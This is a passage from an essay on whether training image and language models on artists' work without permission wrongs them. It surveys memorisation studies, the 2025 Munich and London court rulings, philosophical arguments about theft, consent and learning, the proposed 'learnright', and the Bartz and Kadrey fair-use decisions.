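To measure how much Stable Diffusion had memorised, Nasr and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in its training data and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so if at least ten of the 500 images were nearly identical, the researchers suspected a memorised picture and compared the images with the training data. They found 94 near-copies by a strict numerical measure, and 109 when they also judged by eye. The lower count is about one for every 3,700 captions, and these were the captions most likely to produce copies.

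Nearly all of these pictures had at least a hundred near-duplicates in the training data. More than half were photographs of a recognisable person, and most of the others showed products for sale, logos or posters. About a third came with a notice expressly reserving copyright. Few were the kind of illustration that the protesters make.

The same method worked better on Imagen, an image generator that Google had not released. It recovered 23 pictures from just 1,000 captions. Of 500 pictures that the researchers picked because they were unusual, Imagen reproduced three, each of which occurred only once in its training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 such pictures. The researchers suspect that Imagen memorised more because it had more weights, trained for longer and saw fewer pictures. Among small networks that they trained themselves, those that made better pictures also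 leaked more about which pictures had been in their training data.

These numbers probably understate memorisation in one respect, because an image counted only if it almost exactly matched a training picture. A recognisable portrait of Barack Obama did not count because it was not close enough to any one photograph. The study was not designed to measure imitation of style, and the models it examined are now four years old. Removing duplicate training images should reduce memorisation, but larger networks may increase it.

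Small, specialised models are probably more prone to memorisation. Many users take a finished generator and train it further on a few pictures of one person or by one artist. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a way to recover those pictures from models that users have posted online. It points out that some of the usual defences depend on careful selection from a large collection, which is impractical for someone with only a few pictures, and that others are safeguards during generation, which don't weaken the attack when the weights are public. So a hobbyist who trains on thirty drawings by one illustrator may create a greater risk of close copies than a company that trains on millions of artists' work.

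Language models memorise too. The best-known example from 2025 comes from a lawsuit over song lyrics.

### Munich and London

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions about whether a trained model contains copies of the works in its training data.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters in Germany, sued two companies in the OpenAI group over the lyrics of nine well-known songwriters. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, and that ChatGPT returned large parts of them word for word when users asked simple questions. The court largely agreed, finding that the models behind ChatGPT versions 4 and 4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that this was in itself a reproduction under copyright law. CMS, another law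 firm, reports that the court thought it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many weights. German law lets companies copy works to analyse them, but according to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (2025), the court applied that exception only to the preparation of the training data, not to the training itself.

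In the London case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* reports that Getty dropped its claim about training because there was too little connection with the United Kingdom. Getty also dropped its copyright claim about the pictures that users generated, after Stability had blocked the relevant prompts. Getty still argued that the model was itself an "infringing copy", which Stability had unlawfully brought into the country. The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, rejected this argument. Wiggin (2025) quotes her description of the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

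Although that description sounds like the apprenticeship analogy, the judge was deciding whether the weights were a copy, not whether a model learns as a person does. She also had little reason to examine memorisation because, according to Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, both sides had agreed that the weights did not store visual information from the training data. But in Munich, GEMA could show the court lyrics the chatbot had produced. The two courts had different facts before them, and both may have been right about those facts. Nasr and colleagues had extracted near-copies of about a hundred pictures from Stable Diffusion, so the London judgment should not be read as evidence that the model had memorised nothing. Nor does the memorisation of some lyrics show that a model contains everything it trained on.

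The courts also seem to have understood copying differently. *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a post on the legal blog TechnoLlama, objects to the idea that the lyrics were stored. It argues that copyright gives an author control over reproduction, not memorisation, so what matters is that the model could reproduce the lyrics and did.

Both courts held the developer responsible for at least some of what its model produced. The Munich court treated the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers as a further infringement by OpenAI, even though users had asked for them. It dismissed a separate claim that the chatbot had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. In London, the judge did not decide whether generated pictures infringed copyright, but she found that some pictures from early versions of Stable Diffusion infringed Getty's trade marks. Faegre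 Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this infringement as limited and historic. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, adds that Stability could not pass this liability on to its users.

Neither decision is final. Getty has permission to appeal, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the case would go before the Court of Appeal in 2026. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in summer 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de. It also describes a second victory for GEMA in Munich, on 31 July 2026, against the music generator Suno over six songs including "Atemlos" and "Mambo No. 5". Suno can still appeal. The European Union's highest court may eventually settle part of the matter. One of its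 advisers has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

### What a student does differently

Training a model resembles learning by copying in several ways. Both repeat a cycle of attempt, comparison with the original and correction. Both pick up a style from many examples, much as Cennini promised the pupil who kept to one master. In both, repetition fixes a particular work in memory.

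But a student practises making pictures, and Salvaggio says he doesn't know any artists who learned to make art just by looking at it. Someone copying a Raphael has to decide which line to draw first, how hard to press and how to mix the colour of the skin. The network receives only finished pictures, with nothing about how anyone made them.

Salvaggio's further claim that training lacks feedback is too strong, because the program corrects the network at every step, far more often than any teacher could. But the loss only measures how far each number was from the right one, while a teacher might explain that the hand is wrong because the wrist cannot bend that way. Human taste does have some influence, because Stable Diffusion's developers filtered the later training data with a program that scores pictures for aesthetic quality. Salvaggio is right, though, that the model does not improve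 when a user keeps one picture and throws another away, unless a developer trains it again.

Students also look at the world. Cennini ranked drawing from nature above copying any master, while a model is trained only on pictures that other people took or made. Photographs carry a great deal of information about the world, though, and artists also rely on other people's pictures. Dürer made his woodcut of a rhinoceros without having seen one. But he had seen other animals and had a body himself, so he knew from experience how many legs an animal could stand on. The small networks that gave trousers a third leg had no such experience.

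A student tends to remember more of most pictures than an image model does. A student who has spent a week copying a painting could probably sketch its composition a month later, while nobody could get an ordinary training picture back out of Stable Diffusion. For a few pictures repeated many times in its training data, though, the model can produce a more exact copy than any human could draw from memory. The gap in exact recall is smaller for words, because many people know all the lyrics of "Atemlos" by heart.

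Finally, a student exists before she sees any art, and has her own reasons for wanting to paint. Salvaggio points out that no model existed until a company collected pictures and made a product out of them.

### When the differences would matter morally

None of these differences shows by itself that training wrongs anyone. Suppose a company built a robot, hired a drawing teacher for it, and sent it to sketch in museums and draw from life until it could imitate a living illustrator's style. If the company then sold the robot's pictures by the million, the illustrator would lose as many commissions as to an image model, even though the robot had learned much as a student does. Now suppose a boy taught himself to paint from finished pictures in books. His method would be closer to the model's, but nobody would think he had wronged the painters. So practice, feedback and drawing from life can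 matter to whether a model really learns, but they don't decide whether its makers have treated artists fairly.

Memorisation is more directly connected to a moral wrong, since a near-copy can take a sale from the original or deceive a buyer. The same concern applies to a forger with an excellent memory, so it is not new to AI. But a model's memory, unlike a person's, can be copied and given to others. A singer can only perform a song she remembers or write it down, whereas a company that releases a model's weights gives everyone who downloads them whatever the model has memorised, including pictures the company doesn't know are there.

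The student's being a person might matter too, if we let people learn from others' work without permission out of respect for persons. The number of pictures a model can produce might also matter, and federal judges in the United States have disagreed about whether such scale does when comparing training to teaching children to write. Neither question depends on how a network adjusts its weights. An illustrator who complains that nobody asked her permission would have the same complaint if the model had learned exactly as a student does.

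## Is it wrong to train on artists' work without asking or paying?

Many artists say that developers stole their work. Bonner (2026) recounts in *Changing the Conversation on Art + AI* that the artist Molly Crabapple told *60 Minutes* that generative AI was "the greatest art heist in history". She said museum thieves take two or three paintings, while the developers took billions of images. President Donald Trump disagrees. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) opens with his remark, from mid-2025, that licensing everything AI companies train on is "not doable". He compared training to reading a book, since readers don't pay the author for what they learn.

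Training differs from theft because the artists still have their pictures, and from reading because readers or their libraries usually pay for the book. Philosophers have been trying since 2024 to say more precisely what might be wrong with training without permission or payment. Bozenhard (2026) argues in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* that the central difficulty is describing a right that would let creators restrict AI training without also restricting human learning. If an illustrator may forbid a company to train on her pictures, it isn't obvious why she may not forbid a student to study them.

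### What did the developers take?

In *AI Art is Theft*, Goetze argues that the protesters use "theft" in several senses, most of which don't fit the case. A 2023 open letter also used the word "heist", but a heist harms owners because they no longer have the picture. Goetze reads "heist" as emphasis and thinks that critics who rebut it as a literal claim are arguing in bad faith.

Plagiarism, which he defines as wrongly claiming to have made what somebody else made, fits some uses of generators. A user might pass off as their own a picture that the model had memorised, though models seldom produce such copies. A student who passes off a generated image as a painting deceives the teacher but steals nothing from the artists in the training data. Imitating one artist's style is closer to what the protesters resent, but novices have always imitated artists they admire, so a defender could call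 it merely an immature use of a generator. All these wrongs depend on what somebody does with a finished picture, so training would be innocent if nobody committed them.

Goetze settles on theft of labour. He doesn't mean what Marx meant, that factory owners pay workers less than their work is worth. Illustrators own their tools and never worked for the developers, who simply took the product of their labour and paid nothing. To explain why that is wrong, he borrows from John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who derived property from labour:

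1. People own themselves, and therefore their labour.
2. Someone who works on materials she is entitled to use mixes her labour with them, and so owns the result.
3. Artists work on materials that belong to nobody, such as language, ideas, stories and techniques, or on works whose copyright has expired.
4. So artists own the works they make.
5. Developers use those works to build models without the artists' permission.
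6. So developers take what belongs to the artists.

A digital artist had already made much the same argument in a tweet. Bakers pay farmers for wheat, the artist wrote, but developers have built robots that harvest farmers' fields without asking and deliver the wheat to bakers. In Goetze's version, a thief bakes a cake with stolen grain. The baking is real work, but it doesn't give the thief a right to the cake.

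Philosophers have long doubted step 2. Robert Nozick asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has only wasted the juice. Others read Locke as rewarding labour because it is unpleasant, which would leave out artists who enjoy their work. Goetze sets Nozick's doubt aside. He answers the second objection by arguing that much artistic work is tedious, and that people who like working with their hands still own what they make.

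The move from step 5 to step 6 is weaker, because owning something doesn't mean controlling every use of it. A homeowner can keep strangers out, but cannot stop a passing architect from noticing how the porch meets the roof. An illustrator whose drawing is used for training still has it and can sell it the next day, whereas a farmer loses the grain that a thief takes. Locke's argument shows that developers act wrongly only if training on a picture is more like taking grain than like noticing a porch, and we can't settle that from his theory of labour.

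Goetze recognizes part of this problem, since human artists also learn from pictures that belong to others. To avoid concluding that either most art is theft or none is, he argues that AI training differs in three ways: developers violate artists' consent, cause an unjust distribution of opportunities, and repeat a pattern of extraction familiar from colonial history.

### Agreeing to be seen

The illustrator Karla Ortiz uses Glaze, a program that alters pictures to confuse models that train on them. In explaining why, she described the work that developers collected as "my artwork, that's my life". Goetze connects her complaint to Kant's principle that nobody should treat another person merely as a means. But artists rarely ask each other for permission either, even when they imitate one another closely, so he cannot say that using a picture without asking is always disrespectful.

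His solution is to ask what people who share pictures have come to expect. Artists generally welcome other people's learning from their work, so a student has their permission without asking, but artists had no such understanding with developers. He compares this to Facebook, whose users shared personal details to keep up with friends while the company used those details to target advertisements. The designer Louie Mantia makes the point more bluntly in *Training AI* (2024), where he says "public" means that people are free to look at a web page, not to use what is on it.

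If this is right, the two cases differ in kind, because the student has a permission that the developer would lack even if it collected only a few pictures.

But the argument depends heavily on what artists expected. Search engines copied web pages in bulk for decades before image generators existed, so artists had some reason to know that machines were collecting their pictures. They may reasonably have welcomed this, since search engines sent them visitors. Expectations also change, and an illustrator who posts a drawing in December 2026 almost certainly knows that companies may train on it. If the only wrong were surprising her, developers could avoid it by announcing their plans. But a burglar doesn't gain permission to enter a house by announcing when he will come. So Goetze needs the further claim that artists are entitled to refuse, whatever they expect.

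### Unequal gains and an old pattern

Goetze's argument about distribution draws on another passage in Locke, who allows people to take things from the common stock only if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Training doesn't use pictures up, so the rule doesn't apply directly. But Goetze thinks it can extend to other goods if combined with the work of John Rawls, the American philosopher who held that inequalities in income and opportunity are just only if they benefit the worst off. Generators threaten the income of people who had little to begin with, such as the low-paid workers in East Asia who do much of the world's animation, while the gains go to companies like Google and Microsoft.

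He adds that this injustice would continue even if developers paid royalties. That is probably true, but it counts against calling the injustice theft, because if paying for the pictures wouldn't end it, failing to pay for them didn't cause it. A company could train a model entirely on paintings by artists who died before 1900 and still take work from living illustrators. A human competitor who works quickly and cheaply also takes some of their work, so the difference is one of degree. Judging how large it is requires evidence about jobs and income, not about who owned the pictures.

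Rawls also counted the social bases of self-respect among the goods that a society distributes, and Goetze's argument is stronger here. It may be a small slight when one company ignores one artist's wishes, but when an entire industry ignores the wishes of an entire profession, artists may conclude that nobody thinks their wishes matter. Even this argument assumes that artists had a legitimate claim to be asked.

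The pattern of extraction comes from the scholar Shoshana Zuboff. A powerful party takes a resource, declares a right to it, extracts the value and keeps the profits, while threatening the existence of the people who had the resource before. Zuboff finds this pattern in the Spanish conquest of Central America and in Google's collection of data, and Goetze adds image generators. The comparison helps explain why the developers' confidence makes artists so angry. But the conquest was wrong because people lost their land, their freedom and often their lives, while what artists have lost through training is disputed. The resemblance can't show that training wrongs artists, though it makes the wrong more serious if training does wrong them.

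### David Davidson's complaints

Shoemaker (2024), in *Is AI Art Theft?*, denies that training on artists' work without permission wrongs them. He imagines David Davidson, a digital artist who lives on commissions and whose fans begin posting Midjourney pictures in his style. One fan, who has commissioned a drawing of Sherlock Holmes playing chess with Watson, posts Midjourney's version while Davidson is still working on his own. Davidson has lost work to a cheaper and faster rival, which is displacement. Midjourney's developer also profits from the style and audience he built without contributing to the cost, which is free riding. And he no longer controls what appears in his style, which may be used on posters for political causes he detests.

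Shoemaker considers displacing artists a serious harm, but a separate issue from taking their work. Power looms ruined weavers without using their ideas or property. Artists have no better claim than other workers to protection from new machines, and copyright was never meant to provide it.

Shoemaker addresses free riding by comparing copyrights with patents. The owner of an American patent can forbid others to make, use or sell the invention. To get one, an inventor must show that the invention is new, useful and not obvious, and only 55.8 per cent of applications between 1996 and 2005 succeeded. An artist gets a copyright automatically by making something original in a lasting form. Copyright is much easier to get and correspondingly narrower, protecting mainly against copying. Davidson wants a share of whatever value others get from his work, which would turn his copyright into something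 like a patent. But nearly every artist uses other artists' work to make new work. If they all held such rights, an illustrator would need a licence from everybody who had influenced her, and struggling artists would probably pay far more to the big sellers of images than they received.

Davidson's complaint about control fits a different tradition, which treats a work as an extension of its author's person. In a 1785 essay, Kant argued that a book is a speech by its author, so a printer who publishes it without permission makes the author speak against his will. Shoemaker accepts that a Midjourney user could wrong Davidson in roughly this way, for instance by presenting a generated poster as Davidson's work. But training a model does not present anything to an audience, and a machine-made picture in Davidson's style is no more his speech than one made by another artist.

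Shoemaker concludes that these complaints either have nothing to do with taking or would apply equally to ordinary artists. A right against AI training alone would be ad hoc, since its only purpose would be to protect one profession from disruption.

Part of this case rests on the claim that generators contain no copies. Shoemaker imagines a visitor to the Louvre who inspects all the sculptures and fills a notebook with their typical heights, materials, curves and shadows, and how these go together. Selling the notebook to a sculptor would not be selling copies of the sculptures. The notebook is a fair comparison for most of what Stable Diffusion retains, but not for the hundred or so pictures that researchers extracted from it, or for the lyrics in the Munich case. Developers also download the pictures they train on, whereas the visitor only looks. These objections concern particular copies.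 Davidson would still object if a developer deleted its downloads and prevented memorisation, but Shoemaker thinks his remaining complaints apply to human artists too.

Shoemaker does allow one morally important difference between human artists and AI generators. Human artists who draw on older work are like native plants growing in soil that earlier plants made. They add to the soil, and each takes up only so much room. Generators are like an invasive species. The problem is that the invasive species may destroy the ecosystem, not that it uses soil it didn't make, since the native plants didn't make the soil either. Shoemaker therefore wants much more public funding for the arts instead of stronger copyright. Shoemaker agrees with Goetze about the harm but disagrees about whether to call it "theft".

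### Rutkowski and Studio Ghibli

Two real disputes over style differ in which of Davidson's complaints apply. Greg Rutkowski, whose name became a popular prompt, works for hire. He and other artists report that clients became less interested once generators could imitate their work convincingly. So he can complain of displacement and free riding as well as loss of control.

In March 2025, people used ChatGPT's new image generator to turn family photographs and internet jokes into scenes resembling the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. Hardly any of these people would otherwise have commissioned a drawing from the studio. Its more plausible complaint is that strangers now decide what its style illustrates. Commentators cited in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* thought that imitating the style alone broke no copyright rule, but that training on the films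 without a licence could cause legal trouble.

People may also imitate a style by hand. Silk (2025), in *The Merits (and Misgivings) of Gen-AI Art*, mentions the video game *Cuphead*, which obviously borrows from early Disney cartoons without infringing Disney's rights. If the makers of *Cuphead* did nothing wrong, imitating a style is not wrong in itself, and the objection to Ghibli-style pictures must concern something else, such as how many there are or how the model learned to make them.

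Impersonation is a better complaint, though people were doing it long before generators. Far-right trolls once altered Sarah Andersen's web comics to carry racist messages, and she had to explain to angry readers that the edited comics were not hers. Soon afterwards she learned that generators could mimic aspects of her style. A better generator would make this kind of impersonation easier, but the wrong would be the same, so the difference is one of degree.

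One of Rutkowski's complaints is harder to match with a human case. His name became a feature of the product, because anyone could put it in a prompt to get better pictures. Human imitators have often advertised work "in the manner of" a famous artist, but they were selling their own skill at imitation. The developers hadn't set out to imitate Rutkowski, and presumably didn't know the model could do it until users found out.

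### Freedom of thought

Shoemaker found no reason other than protecting jobs why artists should be able to stop machines from learning but not people. James McIntyre suggests one in *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026). As Bozenhard summarises it, the argument supposes that artists hold broad rights over their work, similar to patents. When a person learns from a picture, their right to freedom of thought normally outweighs the artist's rights. A model has no moral status and therefore no right to freedom of thought, so nothing outweighs the artist's rights and the developer needs permission.

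This is a difference in kind, and it isn't arbitrary. People can't help learning from what they see, and nobody could enforce a ban on it without policing their minds. But a company can leave a picture out of its training data, and an inspector could check whether the picture was used.

However, this difference by itself doesn't show that artists have a right to restrict learning from their work. Freedom of thought only explains why a student would be exempt from that right. McIntyre himself ends up doubting that artists have such a broad right.

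Perault (2026), in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, asks whether people should lose their freedom to learn because they use machines to do it. Surely they should not. A historian who uses software to compare ten thousand portraits learns something about portraits, and freedom of thought plausibly protects that. But when a company trains an image generator, its engineers learn about training models rather than drawing, and they could learn that from pictures whose owners had agreed to their use. The freedom-to-learn argument therefore protects the historian better than the company, although many real projects fall somewhere between the two.

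### Galleries and cameras

Because of his doubts, McIntyre prefers an argument that doesn't give artists such broad rights. He argues that a website's owner may let people look at the pictures and forbid programs that collect them for training, just as a gallery may admit visitors and forbid photography. Nobody has to show that a camera differs from an eye, or that a million photographs are worse than one, because the owner sets the terms of entry.

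Atkinson (2025) develops a similar legal idea in *In the Mood to Exclude*. He argues that websites are personal property, distinct from the copyrighted material on them, and that American courts have been too quick to dismiss trespass claims when a company's programs did not damage a server.

But, as Bozenhard points out, this right belongs to the owner of the website, who is often not the artist. McIntyre expects artists to negotiate. A few famous ones could, but most depend on galleries and platforms for their audience and have little to bargain with. Meta trains its models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to refuse. An illustrator who finds her clients on Instagram can accept this or give up the clients. Even if she shows her work only on her own site, a stranger could repost it on a site that allows training.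 Mantia notes that people constantly post work that isn't theirs.

Owners' powers over visitors also have limits. Perault gives the example of a website whose terms require visitors to hop on one foot while reading, which no court would enforce. He also argues that platforms shouldn't decide for users whether developers may have their posts. Bozenhard, who wants to restrict AI companies, shares this worry with an investor in them.

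The gallery argument distinguishes machines from people only if the owner sets different rules for them. A museum can also ban pencils, and the Louvre already restricts painters. So the argument shows that training can be wrong where someone has forbidden it, but not that a machine's learning is morally different from a student's.

### Answering for one's influences

Bozenhard looks for a difference between artists and models that doesn't depend on who owns the website. He starts with moral responsibility, which people have and models, on most accounts, do not. Artists have what he calls inspirational responsibility, which covers how they use and engage with other people's work. Its aesthetic side is about whether they do something inventive with what they borrow, and its moral side is about whether they give credit and respect others' interests. On the aesthetic side, we praise James Joyce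 for what he made of Homer in *Ulysses*, and may blame a fan fiction author who adds nothing to the original. On the moral side, we blame a plagiarist for not giving credit.

Artists can also be expected to explain their influences. Somebody can ask a painter why she took a pose from Goya, and she can give a reason, good or bad. Bozenhard says this applies even to learning that leads to no work, since we would sometimes ask a person why he was reading a book full of misogynistic jokes. Nobody asks a model to explain what it learned from. He argues that habits of attribution, trust and originality depend on artists answering for their influences, which would be a reason to restrict training without restricting how students learn.

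The obvious objection is that developers can answer for their models, just as a photographer can explain why they photographed a painting even though the camera can't. Bozenhard replies only briefly, saying that responsibility may then be so widely distributed that there is too much of it. This is unconvincing, because hundreds of people work on a film and we still know whom to blame if the studio steals the script. The courts in Munich and London had little difficulty holding a company liable for some of what its model produced.

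Despite the objection, the painter still has a relationship with Goya's work that a developer doesn't have with any artist's. A developer can explain why it collected 160 million pictures, but the explanation will be the same for all of them, probably that they were available and the model needed a lot of examples. It can't say what it saw in any particular drawing, because usually nobody there looked at it. A user who types Rutkowski's name does choose him and could be asked to justify the choice, so the user may bear some inspirational responsibility.

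It is less clear why the missing relationship should give artists a right to refuse. People ship pictures, insure them and index them for search engines without engaging with them, and the artists have no complaint. Bozenhard acknowledges that he hasn't yet worked out what property right would follow from his argument. He has described a difference in kind between artists and models, but he hasn't shown that it makes training wrong.

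### Does one picture matter?

Defenders of this training sometimes reply that no single artist has much to complain about, because no single picture has much effect on the model. Silk says that one image has an "infinitesimal impact" on a model trained on libraries of them. He uses this to argue that adding an image to a dataset isn't a clear case of copyright infringement, not that doing so is ethical. He thinks free riding is often the better objection to training.

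The small difference each picture makes to a model does affect how much a developer would owe. Suppose the developers of Stable Diffusion had set aside 16 million dollars for their roughly 160 million training pictures. Each picture would have earned ten cents, and an illustrator with 300 of them would have received 30 dollars. That may be a fair price, but a low price doesn't entitle a buyer to take something without asking. No single kilowatt-hour makes a noticeable difference to a model either, yet developers pay for all the electricity they use. Copyhype, a copyright blog, asks why authors should be the only suppliers whose attempts to charge are considered illegitimate.

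Oddly, the argument also becomes a better excuse as the company takes more. Each drawing would matter a great deal if a developer trained on only thirty, but none would if it trained on a billion. A bank clerk who moved a hundredth of a cent from each of a billion accounts would have 100,000 dollars, and couldn't defend himself by pointing out how little each customer had lost. Unlike those customers, an artist loses nothing through training alone, but that is a different defence, and it doesn't depend on the size of each contribution.

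An artist's small contribution is also an average over all the uses of a model. Rutkowski's pictures may have had almost no effect on a generated photograph of a kitchen, but a large effect on every fantasy scene that people made by putting his name in the prompt.

The hobbyist who trains a model on one illustrator's thirty drawings shows which of these arguments depend on scale. He displaces almost nobody, has no part in a pattern of conquest, and can explain why he chose each drawing. Each is a thirtieth of his training data, so he can't claim that it contributed nothing. He benefits from the illustrator's effort without paying, but so would a student who copied the drawings by hand. However, the illustrator's implied permission covers the student and perhaps not the hobbyist. Unlike the hobbyist, the student could also say that a ban would interfere with what goes on in his head. Both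 are differences in kind, and they seem to justify the illustrator in objecting, though many people would call what the hobbyist did inconsiderate rather than theft, especially if he kept the model to himself.

### Copyright and the learnright

Even if developers should ask, it doesn't follow that copyright law should make them. The legal scholar Carys Craig, in *The AI Copyright Trap* (2025), warns against treating copyright as the natural remedy for what AI does to artists. She identifies three routes into the trap, one of which is the belief that copying without permission is inherently wrong. The pupils who traced great masters on Cennini's advice did so without asking, which supports her view. Her warning doesn't undermine Goetze's argument from expectations, which makes the wrong depend on what artists had agreed to. Mantia's claim that artists own what they make and that nobody may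 use it without permission is closer to the mistake Craig describes.

Payments for training might not reach artists. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, says record labels and publishers often fail to pass licensing payments on to them. The blogger giovanh (2025), in *Why training AI can't be IP theft*, thinks replacing creative workers wholesale would be disastrous, but still argues against a right to license training.

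The best-developed proposal for such a right is the "learnright", which Thomas Malone, a professor of management at MIT, suggested in 2023. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) sets out how it might work. It would give copyright holders an exclusive right to license their work for AI training, while human learning would remain free.

Eastwood's *How ‘learnrights’ would compensate creators for AI model training* describes a system in which creators would register the works they wanted to protect, and AI companies would negotiate fees with them or their agents. Malone and Pasquale (2026), in *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need ‘Learnright.'*, compare the agents to ASCAP, which collects royalties for American songwriters. Malone and Pasquale also want compulsory audits of training data, rewards for employees who report unlicensed use, and penalties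 well above the unpaid fees.

Eastwood reports three arguments for the proposal. The first is that if companies can turn people's work into cheap substitutes without paying, fewer people will make new work, and developers will eventually run short of it too. This is a prediction, and people make a lot of art for little or no money, which is a reason to be cautious about it, though less so for expensive work such as news reporting. The authors also find it troubling that American AI companies accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of stealing from them. This is inconsistent of the companies, but they could fix that by dropping the accusation. Finally, the authors rightly say that people should acknowledge their influences, but human artists generally do so without paying.

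Malone and Pasquale add the legal principle of unjust enrichment, under which a court can make someone give up a benefit unfairly gained at another's expense, even without a contract. Shoemaker's objection applies here too. An illustrator who learned her craft from other artists' pictures also benefited from them, and if her gain wasn't at those artists' expense, the developer's defenders will say the developer's gain wasn't either.

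The learnright would only partly meet Goetze's concern for consent. Its supporters call it an opt-in system because creators opt in to the protection. But companies could train freely on any unregistered work, so an artist effectively has to opt out of training. European privacy law, by contrast, requires people to opt in before companies collect their data, as Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* notes. Pasquale and Sun (2024) had earlier proposed an explicit opt-out for copyright owners. Registration is more practical than asking every creator, but it puts the burden on illustrators who may never have heard of the register.

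RightsTech's *Could a 'Learnright' Be the Solution to the AI vs. Copyright Question?* lists further problems. Pasquale and his co-authors do not legally define machine learning, and without a careful definition the law might cover activities that are now legal. If one agent represented every major publisher, it could charge what it liked, while if only a few companies bought licences, they could dictate low prices. It is also unclear whether a developer would have to retrain its model when a licence expired. Visual artists might not benefit most. In the tally RightsTech uses, they had filed 12 of the 128 American lawsuits over AI and copyright, compared with 50 by authors and book publishers.

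Defenders of the learnright justify it mainly by the speed and scale of machine learning. Malone and Pasquale argue that copyright law could leave learning free because no person could absorb thousands of artists' work at once and produce variations on it. They use a difference of degree to justify a rule that treats people and machines as different in kind. This is a reasonable way to write a law, and legislators often do it, for example when they set a voting age. But if an illustrator had registered her drawings, a hobbyist who trained a model on thirty of them would fall under the same rule as a company that trained on billions of images, even though the argument from scale hardly applies to the hobbyist.

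### The freedom to learn

AI companies and their allies reply that everyone should be free to learn, whether or not they use a machine. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Promote the Progress, Legalize Learning* (2025) recommends that the law regulate what models produce and not how they are trained, because copyright should not cover learning "by brains or machines". The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, says that developers should face the same standard as human creators. Perault argues that anyone who can lawfully read something should also be allowed to analyse it and build on it, with or without a machine. Publishers could still charge for access and sue over outputs that copied their work.

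Perault wrote this for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. He says that licensing rules would hurt start-ups most, because large companies can afford lawyers and expensive deals. This may be true, but free training data would also make the firm's investments more valuable. Publishers and record labels have an equally clear interest in charging for that data. Neither interest makes the arguments wrong, but both are a reason to notice when an argument switches between "people" and "AI developers". The freedom Perault defends belongs to people, and most of his examples are of a person asking a program to summarise an article. Building a commercial model from everyone's articles is a different activity, and the appeal of those examples isn't enough to justify it.

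David Atkinson, the lawyer who wants to treat websites as property, uses the comparison with human learning against AI companies. In *Unfair Learning* (2025), he argues that every reason for letting them train without permission applies at least as well to people. On that reasoning, anyone could download a book for free to learn from it, and nobody would have to pay for books again. In *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can't You?*, he challenges readers to find a legal argument that would stop people from doing this.

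Companies that train only on work anyone may lawfully see can reply that a student may also learn from a picture in a shop window. But a student who steals a book to learn from it is still a thief. Perault accepts this and says developers shouldn't get around paywalls to train their models. So even on the companies' own comparison, training on pirated copies wrongs the people who were selling the work. An illustrator whose pictures were on open display needs one of the other arguments to show that training on them is wrong.

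## Do speed and scale make a moral difference?

A popular image generator can produce more pictures in a day than a school of illustrators could in their lifetimes. Defenders of AI developers usually accept this but deny that it matters. In the argument Boyd sets out, a model differs from a student only in quantity and speed, neither of which matters morally. Consent or freedom of thought may also separate the student from the developer, but suppose for now that quantity and speed are the only differences.

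Defenders are partly right that quantity doesn't matter. If a larger practice multiplies every consideration for and against it by the same number, the balance still favors the same side, so if one student does no harm, a thousand doing the same thing do none either. Scale can reverse a verdict only if some considerations grow faster than others, as they did when a camera replaced the woman at her window. The question about training is therefore whether its harms grow faster than its benefits.

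### Two judges and the schoolchildren

In June 2025, two judges on the same federal court in California gave opposite answers within two days of each other. Both cases concerned books and language models, and both AI companies relied on fair use. To decide whether copying is fair use, a judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Copying for a new purpose counts as "transformative", which favours the copier.

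The first ruling was *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers had sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The writers themselves argued that training Claude was like using their books to teach a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Judge William Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that people may have to pay to get a book, but that it would be "unthinkable" to charge them each time they remembered it or drew on it in their own writing.

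Alsup applied the same reasoning to the market. He assumed that training AI models would lead to an explosion of competing works, but he said the writers might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well" would have the same effect. He added that the Copyright Act does not protect authors against competition.

Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court called this comparison "inapt" in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in which thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. He wrote that teaching children to write is not remotely like making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the time and creativity otherwise needed. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, called Alsup's comparison absurd for much the same reason in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear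 Piracy Message*. It also objected that models memorise and reproduce works, but Bartz and her co-plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books.

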